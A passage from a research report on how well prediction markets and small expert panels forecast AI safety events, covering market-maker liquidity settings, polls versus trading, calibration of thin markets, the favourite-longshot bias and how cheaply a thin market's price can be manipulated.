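| Price if the traders dealt only with one another | 10% | 10% |
| Price at which trading stops | 12% | 25% |
| Prices during the second round | 9% to 17% | 23% to 26% |
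| Sponsor's largest loss | $7 | $69 |

With b = 10, someone who checks the market during the second round might see 9% or 17%, depending on who traded last. With b = 100, they would see about 25% each time, which looks more reliable but is further from both the truth and the traders' beliefs. The errors can also cancel. At 17%, the sampling error is 5 percentage points, the bias is −2 and the convergence error is −5, so the price is only 2 points too high.

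Dudík and colleagues prove that, when b is small, the bias grows roughly in proportion to b, while the number of trades needed to get close to the stopping price falls as b rises. In their simulation of ten traders betting on five possible outcomes, a larger b gave a smaller combined error after few trades, and a smaller b did after many. Because an AI safety market may have only a dozen trades before settlement, this favours a fairly large b. But a large b gives the opening price a lot of influence, so the sponsor should choose that price carefully. In the example, opening at 10% instead of 50% would remove the bias for any b. A sponsor who already has a panel's forecast could open the market at that probability.

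Dudík and colleagues recommend setting b in proportion to the total cash that traders are willing to spend, which keeps the bias about the same as the market grows. A sponsor rarely knows that total in advance. No choice of b reduces the sampling error, which shrinks as more traders join if their errors are independent. The analysis doesn't cover traders who share the same mistakes, as AI safety specialists probably do. The model also assumes that traders never learn from the price, but a sharp fall may well make a trader wonder what the others know.

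Hassoun looked for a similar trade-off in real Polymarket prices by estimating how far the price moved towards traders' beliefs in each short period. Prices were most accurate in periods when they moved almost exactly the whole way, with an average Brier score of 0.181. The score was 0.186 when they moved less than halfway on average, and 0.199 when they overshot the most. These differences are small, and the periods when prices overshot may have come from markets on harder questions. The estimates also assume that an LMSR sets Polymarket's prices, but another chapter of the same thesis describes the site as an order book.

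### What a price reveals about beliefs

Even after trading stops, the price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose nine traders with $100 each believe 5%, and a tenth with $900 believes 25%. Their average belief is 7%. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows that the price depends on how the traders treat risk. If they all have the same risk tolerance whatever their wealth, the price tends towards the geometric mean of their beliefs, here about 6%. If each trader's willingness to bet grows in proportion to their wealth (economists call this logarithmic utility), the price is the wealth-weighted average, according to earlier work the paper reviews. Here that is 15%, because the rich trader has half the money. The organiser of an expert panel can choose which average to use, but in a market it depends on the traders' wealth and attitudes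 to risk, which may not be known.

Weighting traders' beliefs by wealth helps if people became rich by forecasting well, as they may have on a site where they have bet for years. In a new market on AI incidents, the richest trader may simply have the best-paid job. The order in which traders arrive can also affect the final price, although Yu and colleagues find that the effect shrinks as the number of traders grows.

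The economist Charles Manski showed that very different beliefs can produce the same price. Suppose ten traders with $10 each are indifferent to risk, so they bet everything on whichever side looks underpriced, and trade only with one another. For each $1 contract, the YES buyer pays p dollars and the NO buyer pays 1 − p. If one person bets on YES and nine bet on NO, the two sides stake $10 and $90, so the price must be 10%. The YES buyer may believe the probability is 11% while the others believe it is 0%, for an average of about 1%. Or she may be certain that the event will happen while the others believe the probability is 9%, for an average of about 18%. The price is 10% in both cases because it depends only on which side each person took.

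The offers in an order book contain more information than the price alone, and Hassoun tries to recover the traders' beliefs from them. People whose beliefs are close to the current price have little reason to post an offer, so the visible offers come disproportionately from people with more extreme views. Hassoun assumes that beliefs follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and that beliefs closer to the midpoint are more likely to be missing from the book. Hassoun then searches by computer for the curve that, after this filtering, best matches the visible offers.

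Hassoun tried this on 100 snapshots of Polymarket's order book during a May 2025 basketball game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics. In the three snapshots that the thesis describes in detail, the correction moved the estimated average belief by no more than two percentage points. Hassoun had no way to check the estimates against the traders' actual beliefs. The fitting procedure also keeps both the curve's parameters above 1, which allows only a single hump. The procedure therefore could not have found two opposing camps like those in the ten-trader example.

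The method also treats the price of each offer as the trader's belief, but the price only sets a limit on that belief. Fay's bid of 20 cents suggests that she thinks the probability of a disclosure is above 20%. Gus's offer to sell at 45 cents suggests that he thinks it is below 45%, so both may believe it is 30%.

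## Should a small group trade or simply state its probabilities?

An organiser who wants to know what Fay and Gus believe about break-ins could just ask them. Psychologists have been more willing to do this than economists, who have tended to trust bets more than answers because a wrong bet loses money.

The first large experiment comparing trading with stating probabilities came out of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and others at the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to prediction polls. Both groups forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Market participants traded with one another through an order book and competed on earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. According to Penn Today's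 *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members and the experiment excluded superforecasters.

In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. The polls were more accurate than the markets when the researchers used a formula to combine the teams' forecasts. The formula favoured recent answers and people with good records, and moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls then had 10 to 20% less error than markets. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

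A new panel of ten has no track record, so it would have to use the plain average of its members' probabilities. A market did beat the plain average, but that market had hundreds of traders and the average included answers that were months old, so the result may not favor trading in a small panel.

### The same people, asked and trading

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared what people said with what they did. They used data from 535 volunteers in one of the tournament's order-book markets. Before placing an order, each trader had to state how likely she thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers could then compare prices with stated beliefs on 113 yes/no questions, with the same people seeing the same information. These are the average Brier scores:

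| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the extremised forecast | 0.210 |

(All the tournament scores in this section add up both outcomes, so a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.5.)

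Dropping old answers accounts for almost half of the improvement from 0.283 to 0.210. Most of the rest comes from weighting people by their records, and very little from extremising. A panel whose members all answer in the same week has no old answers to drop, so even without track records it should expect to score nearer 0.249 than 0.283, at least while its answers are fresh. The remaining gap to the market's 0.227 is small: a forecaster who always gave the correct answer 64.7% would score 0.249, and one who always gave it 66.3% would score 0.227.

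The fully adjusted beliefs did better than the price, but that could be luck (p = 0.15). The average of the two beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, and luck is a poor explanation for that (p = 0.004). The traders evidently knew things that their trades had not put into the price. This is surprising if you expect a market price to reflect what traders know, especially since the volunteers had no reward for stating their beliefs accurately.

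Prices did worst in conditions typical of thin markets. Dana and colleagues estimated that just before settlement, with no gap between the best bid and the best offer, the price beat the fully adjusted beliefs by 0.042. Each additional month before settlement shifted the comparison by 0.014 in favour of the beliefs, and each 10 percentage points of gap shifted it by another 0.02. With no gap, the two were therefore level about three months before settlement. Fay's bid and Gus's offer are 25 points apart, so six months before settlement the same estimates would put stated beliefs ahead by 0.09, more than the difference between the best and worst rows of the table. That calculation assumes that the same pattern holds in much smaller markets and that the organiser has the records needed to adjust the beliefs.

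Even this market relied on fewer people than its total number of traders suggests, because the ten busiest placed about a third of all orders and accounted for 44% of the shares ordered.

### Order book or automated market maker?

A sponsor can avoid the gap between bids and offers by paying for an automated market maker, such as the LMSR. In the tournament's third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to an LMSR market. Over 147 questions, the LMSR market scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245, where lower scores are better. Chance alone would produce a difference this large (14%) about one time in forty.

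The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. It was also further behind soon after a question opened, and had nearly caught up by settlement. Both patterns fit Hanson's argument that a program helps when people have trouble finding someone to trade with. However, the link with the number of traders was weak (a correlation of 0.17). People also chose which questions to trade on, so the questions with few traders may have differed in other ways. A typical question had 75 to 80 traders, far more than a market among AI specialists is likely to attract.

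The researchers advise against using an order book when there are about five or fewer ordinary forecasters per question. Ten specialists for twenty questions would be half a forecaster per question.

### Fewer people, better chosen

In the fourth season, the same team compared LMSR markets with team polls, using both ordinary forecasters and an elite who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. There were 136 questions:

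| | LMSR market | Team poll, with weighting and extremising |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (just over 400 in each) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite forecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using elite forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, even though their groups were much smaller. Using a poll instead of a market improved it by only 0.015, which could easily be due to chance. The elite forecasters' advantage came entirely from better discrimination, since both kinds of forecaster were about equally well calibrated.

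The plain average did better here than in the earlier experiment. For ordinary forecasters it scored 0.228, again worse than the market. For elite forecasters it scored 0.166, slightly better than the market's 0.173. The elite poll had ten teams of 12 to 16 people, and averaging only two of those teams still gave a score of about 0.176. So about 26 elite forecasters who stated their probabilities did roughly as well as 122 who traded.

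Part of the difference may come from discussion, because the poll forecasters could talk to their teammates while the traders worked alone. Many of the elite forecasters also chose which system to join, and most of those chose the poll.

The elite market's prices were too close to 50%. Extremising them by a factor that had worked in the previous season improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed most of the poll's lead. The market's settings may have kept prices near 50%. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money, contracts paid $100, and the liquidity parameter b was 250. A trader who spent the full $10,000 on one question could raise its price from 50% to only about 66%. As in the ten-trader example in the previous section, this much liquidity gives the opening price a lasting influence. An organiser who used the same settings with ten specialists would get prices that hardly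 moved.

AI safety has too few specialists to pick an elite from thousands, as the tournament did. But a panel that meets regularly could learn something about its members' forecasting skill, and a poll is better for this than a market. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. In a market, one large bet can make a mediocre forecaster rich, whereas a Brier score averages over every question. Atanasov said in Scientific American that a record of about twenty questions is enough to be useful for weighting forecasts.

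Hanson accepts these results but worries about who selects the forecasters. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, he argues that a manager who trusts her staff can reasonably restrict a market to the best forecasters, but that in public institutions, interest groups would press for control over who qualifies. The same concern applies if an AI developer chooses the panel that judges its own models. A commenter on his post points out that two of the four researchers, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, founded a company that sells forecasts, so they have a financial interest in the finding that elite forecasters do better.

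That company, Good Judgment, compared its own superforecasters with a much larger market, Polymarket, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*. On central-bank decisions, the superforecasters had an average daily score of 0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket. Many professionals follow interest rates, so the comparison is little evidence of how superforecasters would do on subjects they would have to learn first.

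### Three students and some coins

The tournament groups were all much larger than a panel of ten. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) tested groups of only three students in a laboratory.

In the simple version, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other 40%. Each student privately saw between two and four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. The complex version used three coins in an unknown order, and two of them tended to land the same way. The group had to give a probability for each of the eight possible combinations of heads and tails.

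The groups tried four methods. Two were an order book and the LMSR. The third was pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack, where the winners share the pool. The last was a Delphi poll with five rounds, in which the students saw the group's average between rounds. The experimenters then measured how far each forecast was from the one that somebody who had seen all the flips would have made:

| Method | Average error, simple version | Average error, complex version |
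|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| LMSR | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Pari-mutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With two outcomes, the order book and the poll performed equally well. With eight, the poll performed best and the order book worst, although the poll's lead over the LMSR could be due to chance. The published version of the study, *Prediction Markets* (2010), also concludes that the poll beats the order book when information is complex.

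The researchers offer several explanations. With eight contracts to watch, the students focused on a few and made only about half as many trades per minute as in the simple version. They could also profit from misleading one another in the order book by pushing a price the wrong way and then trading against it. Fourteen students behaved this way in the order book, but only three did in the poll, where everyone's pay depended on the accuracy of the group's final average. This payment scheme might suit a panel of AI specialists, because they would gain by sharing what they know. In a group of ten, however, each member has only a tenth of the influence, so the reward for careful work is weak.

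Averaging also protected the poll from individual mistakes. In the LMSR, whoever trades last sets the forecast, so one confused student could ruin it. In the complex version of the poll, the last student's answer was worse than the average result in 21 of 32 rounds, but the group's forecast was worse in only eight.

No method worked well in absolute terms. In the complex version, the poll beat a forecast that used only the known properties of the coins and ignored all the flips in 31% of rounds. The LMSR beat that forecast in 25% of rounds, and the order book never did. So in most rounds, combining the students' private information made the forecast worse. Only four groups tried each method in each version, and undergraduates new to the task may do worse than specialists would.

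Whether an AI safety question counts as complex depends on how the organiser asks it. "Will any of these four companies disclose a break-in?" has two possible outcomes, while "Which of these four companies will disclose a break-in?" has sixteen. The outcomes for the four companies are also related, because the companies use similar tests and sometimes the same outside partners. McCaslin and colleagues' conditional questions are complex in the same way. For sets of questions like these, the laboratory results favour a poll.

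### Markets among scientists and employees

The closest thing to a market of AI specialists may be the markets in which scientists bet on whether published findings in their own field will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. These markets typically have a few dozen to about a hundred traders each. The traders state their probabilities in a survey before trading, so surveys and trading can be compared directly.

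Anna Dreber and colleagues ran early prediction markets on whether psychology studies would replicate, and reported in 2015 that prices were on the right side of 50% for 71% of the studies, against 58% for the survey. But when Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects in 2021, with 103 findings, the correlation with the results was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer. Trading therefore added very little to what the same scientists had already said. The survey average did about as well even without weights or extremising, perhaps because everyone answered at about the same time. However, replications succeed roughly half the time, so these projects don't show which method is better for rare events.

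Companies have tried small markets too. At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott had small groups of employees trade on future printer sales, and the market came closer than the official forecast in six of eight cases. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz later studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company. The prices had up to 25% less squared error than the companies' expert forecasts, although Google's employees were too optimistic about their own company. Staff at an AI developer might similarly underestimate the chance of a break-in during the year.

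These results show that a small market can beat a company's usual forecasting process, but not that trading was necessary, because nobody asked the same employees for probabilities and averaged them. The official forecasters may also have had aims other than accuracy, such as setting a sales target. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) raises a similar objection to comparing analysts' bets with their written reports. The market may attract analysts who are good with numbers, while those who write reports have to answer for them and so may hedge.

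### Choosing for ten AI specialists

For a panel of ten, the differences in accuracy between a poll and an LMSR market are probably too small or too uncertain to be a good basis for choosing between them. Practical considerations are more useful.

A market takes more of the specialists' time than an organiser may expect. The elite forecasters in the tournament answered over 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each. At that rate, ten specialists with twenty questions would each have to make about 70 forecasts over nine months. If they trade only once, the market is in effect a rather noisy poll. An IDEA panel can finish in about five weeks, but its answers then go out of date, whereas a trader who hears of a new incident can move the market price the same day. A market therefore makes most sense for questions that stay open for many months and on which the specialists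 expect regular news.

Trading also takes more practice. The tournament's forecasters got about an hour of online training. A trader has to judge probabilities like any other forecaster, and also decide how much to stake and when to sell. In Dana and colleagues' data, 16% of orders were at prices where the trader should have expected a loss, given the belief she had just stated. Some of these orders may have been sensible, since people often accept a slightly poor price to lock in a profit. Real money isn't essential. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market with prizes of a few thousand euros a year, reports that its forecasts are about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi.

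Confidentiality is a stronger reason to prefer a poll. A market has to show its price to the traders, so if one of them knows about an undisclosed break-in and buys, the others can see that somebody knows something. Google had this problem because, as its chief economist Hal Varian explained in a remark quoted by Atanasov and colleagues, it most wanted forecasts on subjects so sensitive that "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". In a poll, only the organiser needs to see the answers. This protection disappears if the panel then discusses them, as in the IDEA protocol, so an organiser with very sensitive questions may have to skip the discussion or limit it to people who already have access.

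A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know why the group gave its probability. If the price of a break-in contract rises to 30%, the security team can't tell whether traders are worried about the model or about the test environment, which need different fixes. A panel can write down its reasons as it goes. A market organiser could ask for a probability and a one-sentence explanation with every order, much as Dana and colleagues asked for a probability, but each trade would take longer.

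Most panels of ten should therefore state their probabilities, and those with long-running questions could then open an LMSR market at the panel's probability. Dana and colleagues simulated something similar by averaging stated beliefs with the price for the first 30 days of each question and using the price alone after that. This gave a score of 0.218 and just over half the improvement they got from using beliefs throughout.

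## How well calibrated are thin markets?

An existing prediction market can provide a probability for an AI safety event without convening a panel. For example, a Manifold question on whether an AI agent would seriously damage a major company in 2026 stood at 21% in April, with seven traders. How far to trust that figure depends on how well prices in similarly small markets have matched outcomes.

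Some of the best-known evidence in favour of small markets comes from rowing. Christiansen (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, describes 38 markets on races at five regattas in the summer of 2006. Club rowing gets almost no press coverage, so the rowers held most of the information. The 183 traders used play money, and there were no prizes. Christiansen sorted the 399 contracts by final price into ten groups of about forty. In the highest-priced group, the average price was 49%, and 51% of the boats won. The figures were 20% and 25% in the second group, and 10% and 5% in the third.

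Markets with 16 or more traders were well calibrated. In smaller ones, favourites won more often than their prices implied, and the gap was widest with ten traders or fewer. This was partly because too little trading leaves prices near where they opened, as with the LMSR. Each share bought raised a boat's price by only a tenth of a point. In one ten-boat race, five people placed one order each, and the most expensive boat, Poland, rose from 10% to just 18%.

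The threshold of 16 traders is rough because it comes from comparing ten markets with 16 to 20 traders to seven with 11 to 15. One illness was enough to distort the results for the largest markets. A British boat that had not lost for over two years was trading at 95% when its crew fell ill on the morning of the race and withdrew. Christiansen accepts that there are too few data for firm conclusions.

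Manifold's *Track Record and Accuracy* similarly finds, from the company's own data, that calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines calibration in more detail, with a sample that includes 6,272 Manifold markets on outside events such as elections and technology releases. These markets had a median of 12 traders besides the market's creator. The final prices averaged 42.8%, and 41.9% of the events happened.

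A gap of 0.9 points is small, but individual prices could still be far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average over thousands of markets. Suppose 1,000 thin markets are all priced at 30%, but half of the events have a 10% chance of happening and the other half have a 50% chance. About 300 events will happen, so the prices will look perfectly calibrated even though each is 20 points off.

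### Does more money help?

Polymarket publishes Brier scores for contracts grouped by trading volume. The last column of this table, added for this report, shows how rare the events would have to be for someone to get the same score by always forecasting the events' base rate.

| Volume traded | Brier score | Base rate at which a constant forecast scores the same |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 0.09 | 10% |
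| $10,000 to $25,000 | 0.08 | 9% |
| $25,000 to $100,000 | 0.07 | 8% |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 0.03 | 3% |
| Over $1 million | 0.02 | 2% |

Thin markets have much worse scores, but the table can't show how much of the difference is due to trading volume, because many of the busiest contracts are easy to forecast. An election with twenty candidates produces at least nineteen losing contracts, and people may trade heavily in all of them. In a sample of Polymarket's 2,000 highest-volume contracts, about three-quarters of the prices were at 5% or below.

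Accuracy also depends on when one reads the price. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) quotes a Brier score of 0.058 for Polymarket across some 90,000 predictions, using prices from twelve hours before the markets ended, when the answer is often nearly clear. In Chen and colleagues' data, markets created since the start of 2025 on outside events scored 0.062 on their final prices but 0.183 on their prices one day after opening. A regulator who needs a forecast in January for an event in December should expect a score closer to 0.183.

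Hypermind deals with this by averaging each market's daily Brier scores over its whole life. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error of less than one point over 1,141 markets, and a skill score of 45.6%. The skill score is the percentage by which Hypermind's Brier score is lower than that of a forecaster who gives every outcome the same chance. That baseline is easy to beat when events are rare. If 5% of events happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and predicts 5% every time gets a skill score of 81%.

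*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares markets with the base rate. Most markets that had at least three traders and lasted at least a week beat it. The exceptions were thinly traded markets still many months from settlement, and a typical market on an AI safety event fits that description at the start of the year. Close to settlement, thinly traded markets that lasted less than three weeks improved on the base rate the least.

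Comparisons within one exchange suggest that trading volume matters less than Polymarket's table implies. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) divided 46,282 Kalshi contracts into fifths by volume. Average volume per contract was about $1,500 in the lowest fifth and about $280,000 in the highest. According to the lines they fitted to each group, contracts with a closing price of 5 cents paid out 2.8% of the time in the lowest fifth and 3.5% of the time in the highest. The price was therefore too high in both groups, and nearly 200 times as much trading made little difference.

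The economist Paul Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock of Good Judgment) found in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) that liquidity can make prices less informative. He recorded prices about every half hour between 2003 and 2006 on TradeSports, an exchange for bets on sports and share indexes. He measured liquidity by the gap between the best bid and the best offer, the amount on offer, and volume. Prices in the more liquid markets were no better calibrated and often stayed closer to 50%. He estimated that a financial contract priced at 75% with a two-point gap would have been priced at about 83% with a four-point gap.

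Traders may withdraw their offers when they expect news, which would make illiquid markets look better informed than they are. To account for this, Tetlock used changes in liquidity that coincided with activity in unrelated markets, such as a busy evening of baseball, and got much the same result. He suggests that many people leave offers open, as Gus did overnight, without thinking about what others may know. Better-informed traders accept those offers, but the price hardly moves while plenty of offers remain.

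However, Tetlock left out contracts with less than $100 of trading or a gap of more than 10 points between bid and offer, and Bürgi and colleagues left out those with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 points. Both results are therefore about markets that already work reasonably well. Both studies would have excluded a contract with Fay's bid at 20 cents and Gus's offer at 45, because the gap is 25 points.

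### Why long shots cost too much

The 5-cent contracts on Kalshi illustrate the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are priced too high and likely ones too low. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Large percentage losses on low-priced contracts can result from small errors in probability. If 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price is only two percentage points too high as a probability.

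Part of the explanation lies in how people trade on Kalshi. One trader, the maker, posts an offer, and another, the taker, accepts it. An earlier version of the paper, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), shows how this alone can make long shots expensive. Suppose Gus knows that a developer has a 5% chance of disclosing a break-in. To sell a YES contract he has to put up the rest of the dollar, and he wants an expected return of 4% on that stake. Ignoring fees, the most he can put up is

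0.95 / 1.04 = 91.3 cents,

so the buyer has to pay 8.7 cents for a contract worth 5. If the chance were 95%, the same 4% return would raise the price only from 95 to 95.2 cents, because Gus would have so little money at stake.

Takers lost 31.5% on an average contract and makers 9.6%. Makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so their wish for a return can't fully explain the mispricing. In the 2026 version of the model, Bürgi and colleagues could match the data only by assuming that the average trader's belief lies 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. If it lies 9% of the way, the average trader believes that an event with a true probability of 5% has a probability of about 9%.

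In the thin version of the model, makers rarely find a taker, so they post offers only at prices very favourable to themselves, and the gap between bid and offer widens. On Manifold, a program that isn't designed to earn a return takes the other side of most trades, so the part of the explanation that depends on makers mostly doesn't apply. Traders there may still overestimate small chances, and they have little to gain from correcting one another.

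The rowing markets seem to contradict all this, but the evidence is weak. Their 243 contracts priced below 5% averaged 1.7%, and 1.6% of them won. That was only four boats, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.5% and 4%. Two of the four winners were also among the 44 cheapest contracts, which had an average price of 0.13%.

### Subject and time left

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. Le fits a line in log-odds:

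Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If a is zero and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1 they are too extreme. Here are some of the values of b for Kalshi, with the probability that a price of 20% implies more than a month ahead if a is zero:

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 2 to 7 days | Over a month | Meaning of a 20% price over a month ahead |
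|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 21% |

Prices on political contracts were too close to 50% at almost every point before closing, and Polymarket showed the same pattern. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Le suggests that committed supporters on both sides keep betting against each other, which holds the price near the middle. In most other subjects, prices were too close to 50% mainly when the market was far from closing.

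None of these rows is about AI. Le puts Polymarket's technology launches in "Other", a category that makes up 42.5% of the markets there and has no estimate of its own. A 20% price on an AI event next year could therefore correspond to a probability of 8% if traders behave as they do in politics, or 21% if they behave as they do in entertainment. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise. The analysis also leaves out prices below 5% and above 95%, where many AI safety events belong.

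The political result may not apply to thin markets, because the distortion may come mostly from heavy trading in popular political markets. Le's figures give more weight to larger trades, which are not necessarily better informed. On Kalshi, trades of more than 100 political contracts had a b of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract, though on Polymarket this difference could be due to chance. Bürgi and colleagues, who count every contract equally, found a weaker bias in politics than on Kalshi as a whole.

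### Goals and promises

Chen and colleagues mainly studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but 45.0% of the events happened. In markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, prices were too high by an average of 9.4 points.

Nearly all these markets opened at 50%, with no overestimate at that point. The overestimate appeared within a day, even in markets where the person with the goal never traded. On that first day, other traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points. The correction came late, and much of it came from the person with the goal, whose trades accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the outcome, compared with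 9% for the creators of markets on outside events.

A developer's announced plan resembles a personal goal. If a company promises to publish a safety framework by June, its staff know how the work is going, but outsiders know little beyond the promise. Traders may therefore trust the promise too much, and the price may stay too high until shortly before the deadline. Nobody has tested this for companies, and it may not hold, because a large developer has a public record of kept and missed deadlines, and markets on outside events, including technology releases, were nearly calibrated overall.

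Even if the pattern carries over, subtracting nine points from the forecast for every promise would not help much. When Chen and colleagues used earlier prices to correct later ones, the Brier score for personal goals improved by only 1.5%. The traders' main failing was poor discrimination, meaning they couldn't tell who would succeed, so news about a company's progress would help more than a correction formula.

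The study also gives no reason to lower a market's probability for a break-in, because markets on outcomes that the person did not want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, showed no clear overestimate.

### Some AI markets up close

On 26 February 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both had markets on whether US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would ban Anthropic's Claude by the end of March. Polymarket's price had just fallen to 15%, and people were quoting it as news. A trade of about $1,000 would have moved it by 20 points, so a ten-point move would have cost roughly $500. On Kalshi the gap between the best bid and the best offer was about 40 cents. The displayed probability could jump by more than 20 points depending on whether the last person had bought or sold. These were real-money markets on a widely reported dispute. (A few hundred dollars would also have been enough to move a Polymarket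 contract on Anthropic's valuation by 15 points.)

In Manifold's market on stolen model weights, the automated account's bet of 78 units lowered the price by 3.7 points. If Manifold's simple formula alone set the price, lowering it by ten points would have taken about 250 units, and raising it by ten points about 160. Traders other than the creator bought about 1,500 units over the life of a typical outside-event market in Chen and colleagues' sample. The market had 36 traders, well above the number beyond which Manifold sees no further gain in calibration, but one person with a modest balance could still have moved the price substantially.

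The market on damage from AI agents had seven traders, which is below every threshold in the evidence. About nine in ten Manifold markets on outside events open at 50%. If this one did too, the traders may have thought the probability was lower than 21% but stopped trading before the price fell to their estimate.

A market's price can become stale even when people cite the market. Astral Codex Ten cited a Manifold market on 2 March 2026, and almost nobody traded in it between 9 and 15 March.

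### How to read a thin price

1. Read the settlement rule and write down what the price is about. A market on disclosed thefts does not give the probability of a theft.
2. Find the date of the last trade and check for relevant news since then.
3. In an order book, note the best bid and the best offer instead of the displayed price. If they are more than about 10 points apart, don't quote a single number.
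4. Work out what a ten-point move would cost. If it is less than a well-informed person would earn for an hour's work, an error of that size may last, because nobody has much reason to correct it.
5. Count the traders and look up the opening price. With fewer than about 15 traders, the price may still be too close to where it opened.
6. Compare the price with the base rate, if there is one. When trading is light and settlement is many months away, the base rate may be the better forecast.
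7. Use the known biases to decide which way the price is likely to be wrong, but not to calculate a corrected figure. Long shots are probably too high, and promises may be.
8. Quote the price with its date and the number of traders.

The result for the market on stolen weights might read: "In May 2026, 36 people trading play money put the chance that one of four developers will disclose a theft before 2027 at about 40%. A bet of 160 to 250 units would have moved the estimate by ten percentage points."

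## How easily can a few people distort a thin market or a small panel?

Hana works for an AI developer and wants a break-in by its models to look unlikely. A market on whether the company will disclose such a break-in next year stands at 20%, which is the true probability. The market runs on an LMSR with b = 100, so Hana can push the price down to 5% by spending $139 on NO contracts. If the company discloses no break-in, which has an 80% chance, she makes $17; otherwise she loses the $139. On average, the push costs her $14.

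Anyone who spots the error can expect to gain the same $14 by buying YES contracts until the price is back at 20%. The classic reason not to worry about manipulation is that the manipulator's losses pay other traders to correct the price. Hanson and Oprea's *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) models a manipulator who wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. These traders allow for the push they expect, so the expected bias has no effect on the average price. But their uncertainty about the target gives informed traders more mistakes to profit from, so more people research the question, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

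Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* stresses that the claim is about how people behave when they expect manipulators. If nobody else changes their trades, a manipulator who buys does raise the price. Correcting the price takes traders who notice the push, have the money to reverse it, and have their own evidence about the event. A thin market on AI incidents may have no such traders. Few people look at the price, $14 doesn't pay for an hour of a specialist's time, and a trader without an independent estimate may conclude that Hana knows something.

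### A push that lasted 60 days

Rasooly and Rozzi tested the argument on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. Each market had at least ten traders, with an average of 27, and many were about AI. In some markets, chosen at random, they bet on YES until the price rose by five percentage points. In others they bet on NO until it fell by five, and they left the rest alone. They skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money (about $2 at the time) to move.

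The bets pushed one group of prices up five points and the other down five, which put them ten points apart. Other traders only partly reversed this over the next two months. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Upward and downward bets had roughly equal effects, so nearly three of the original five points remained in each direction.

Some markets recovered better than others. This is how much of the gap had closed after a week:

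| | Yes | No | How often chance alone would produce such a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the same question on Metaculus? | 47% | 23% | 10% |
| Had anyone traded in the previous 24 hours? | 51% | 19% | 4% |
| Did it have at least the median number of traders? | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| Did it have at least the median trading volume? | 31% | 19% | 19% |

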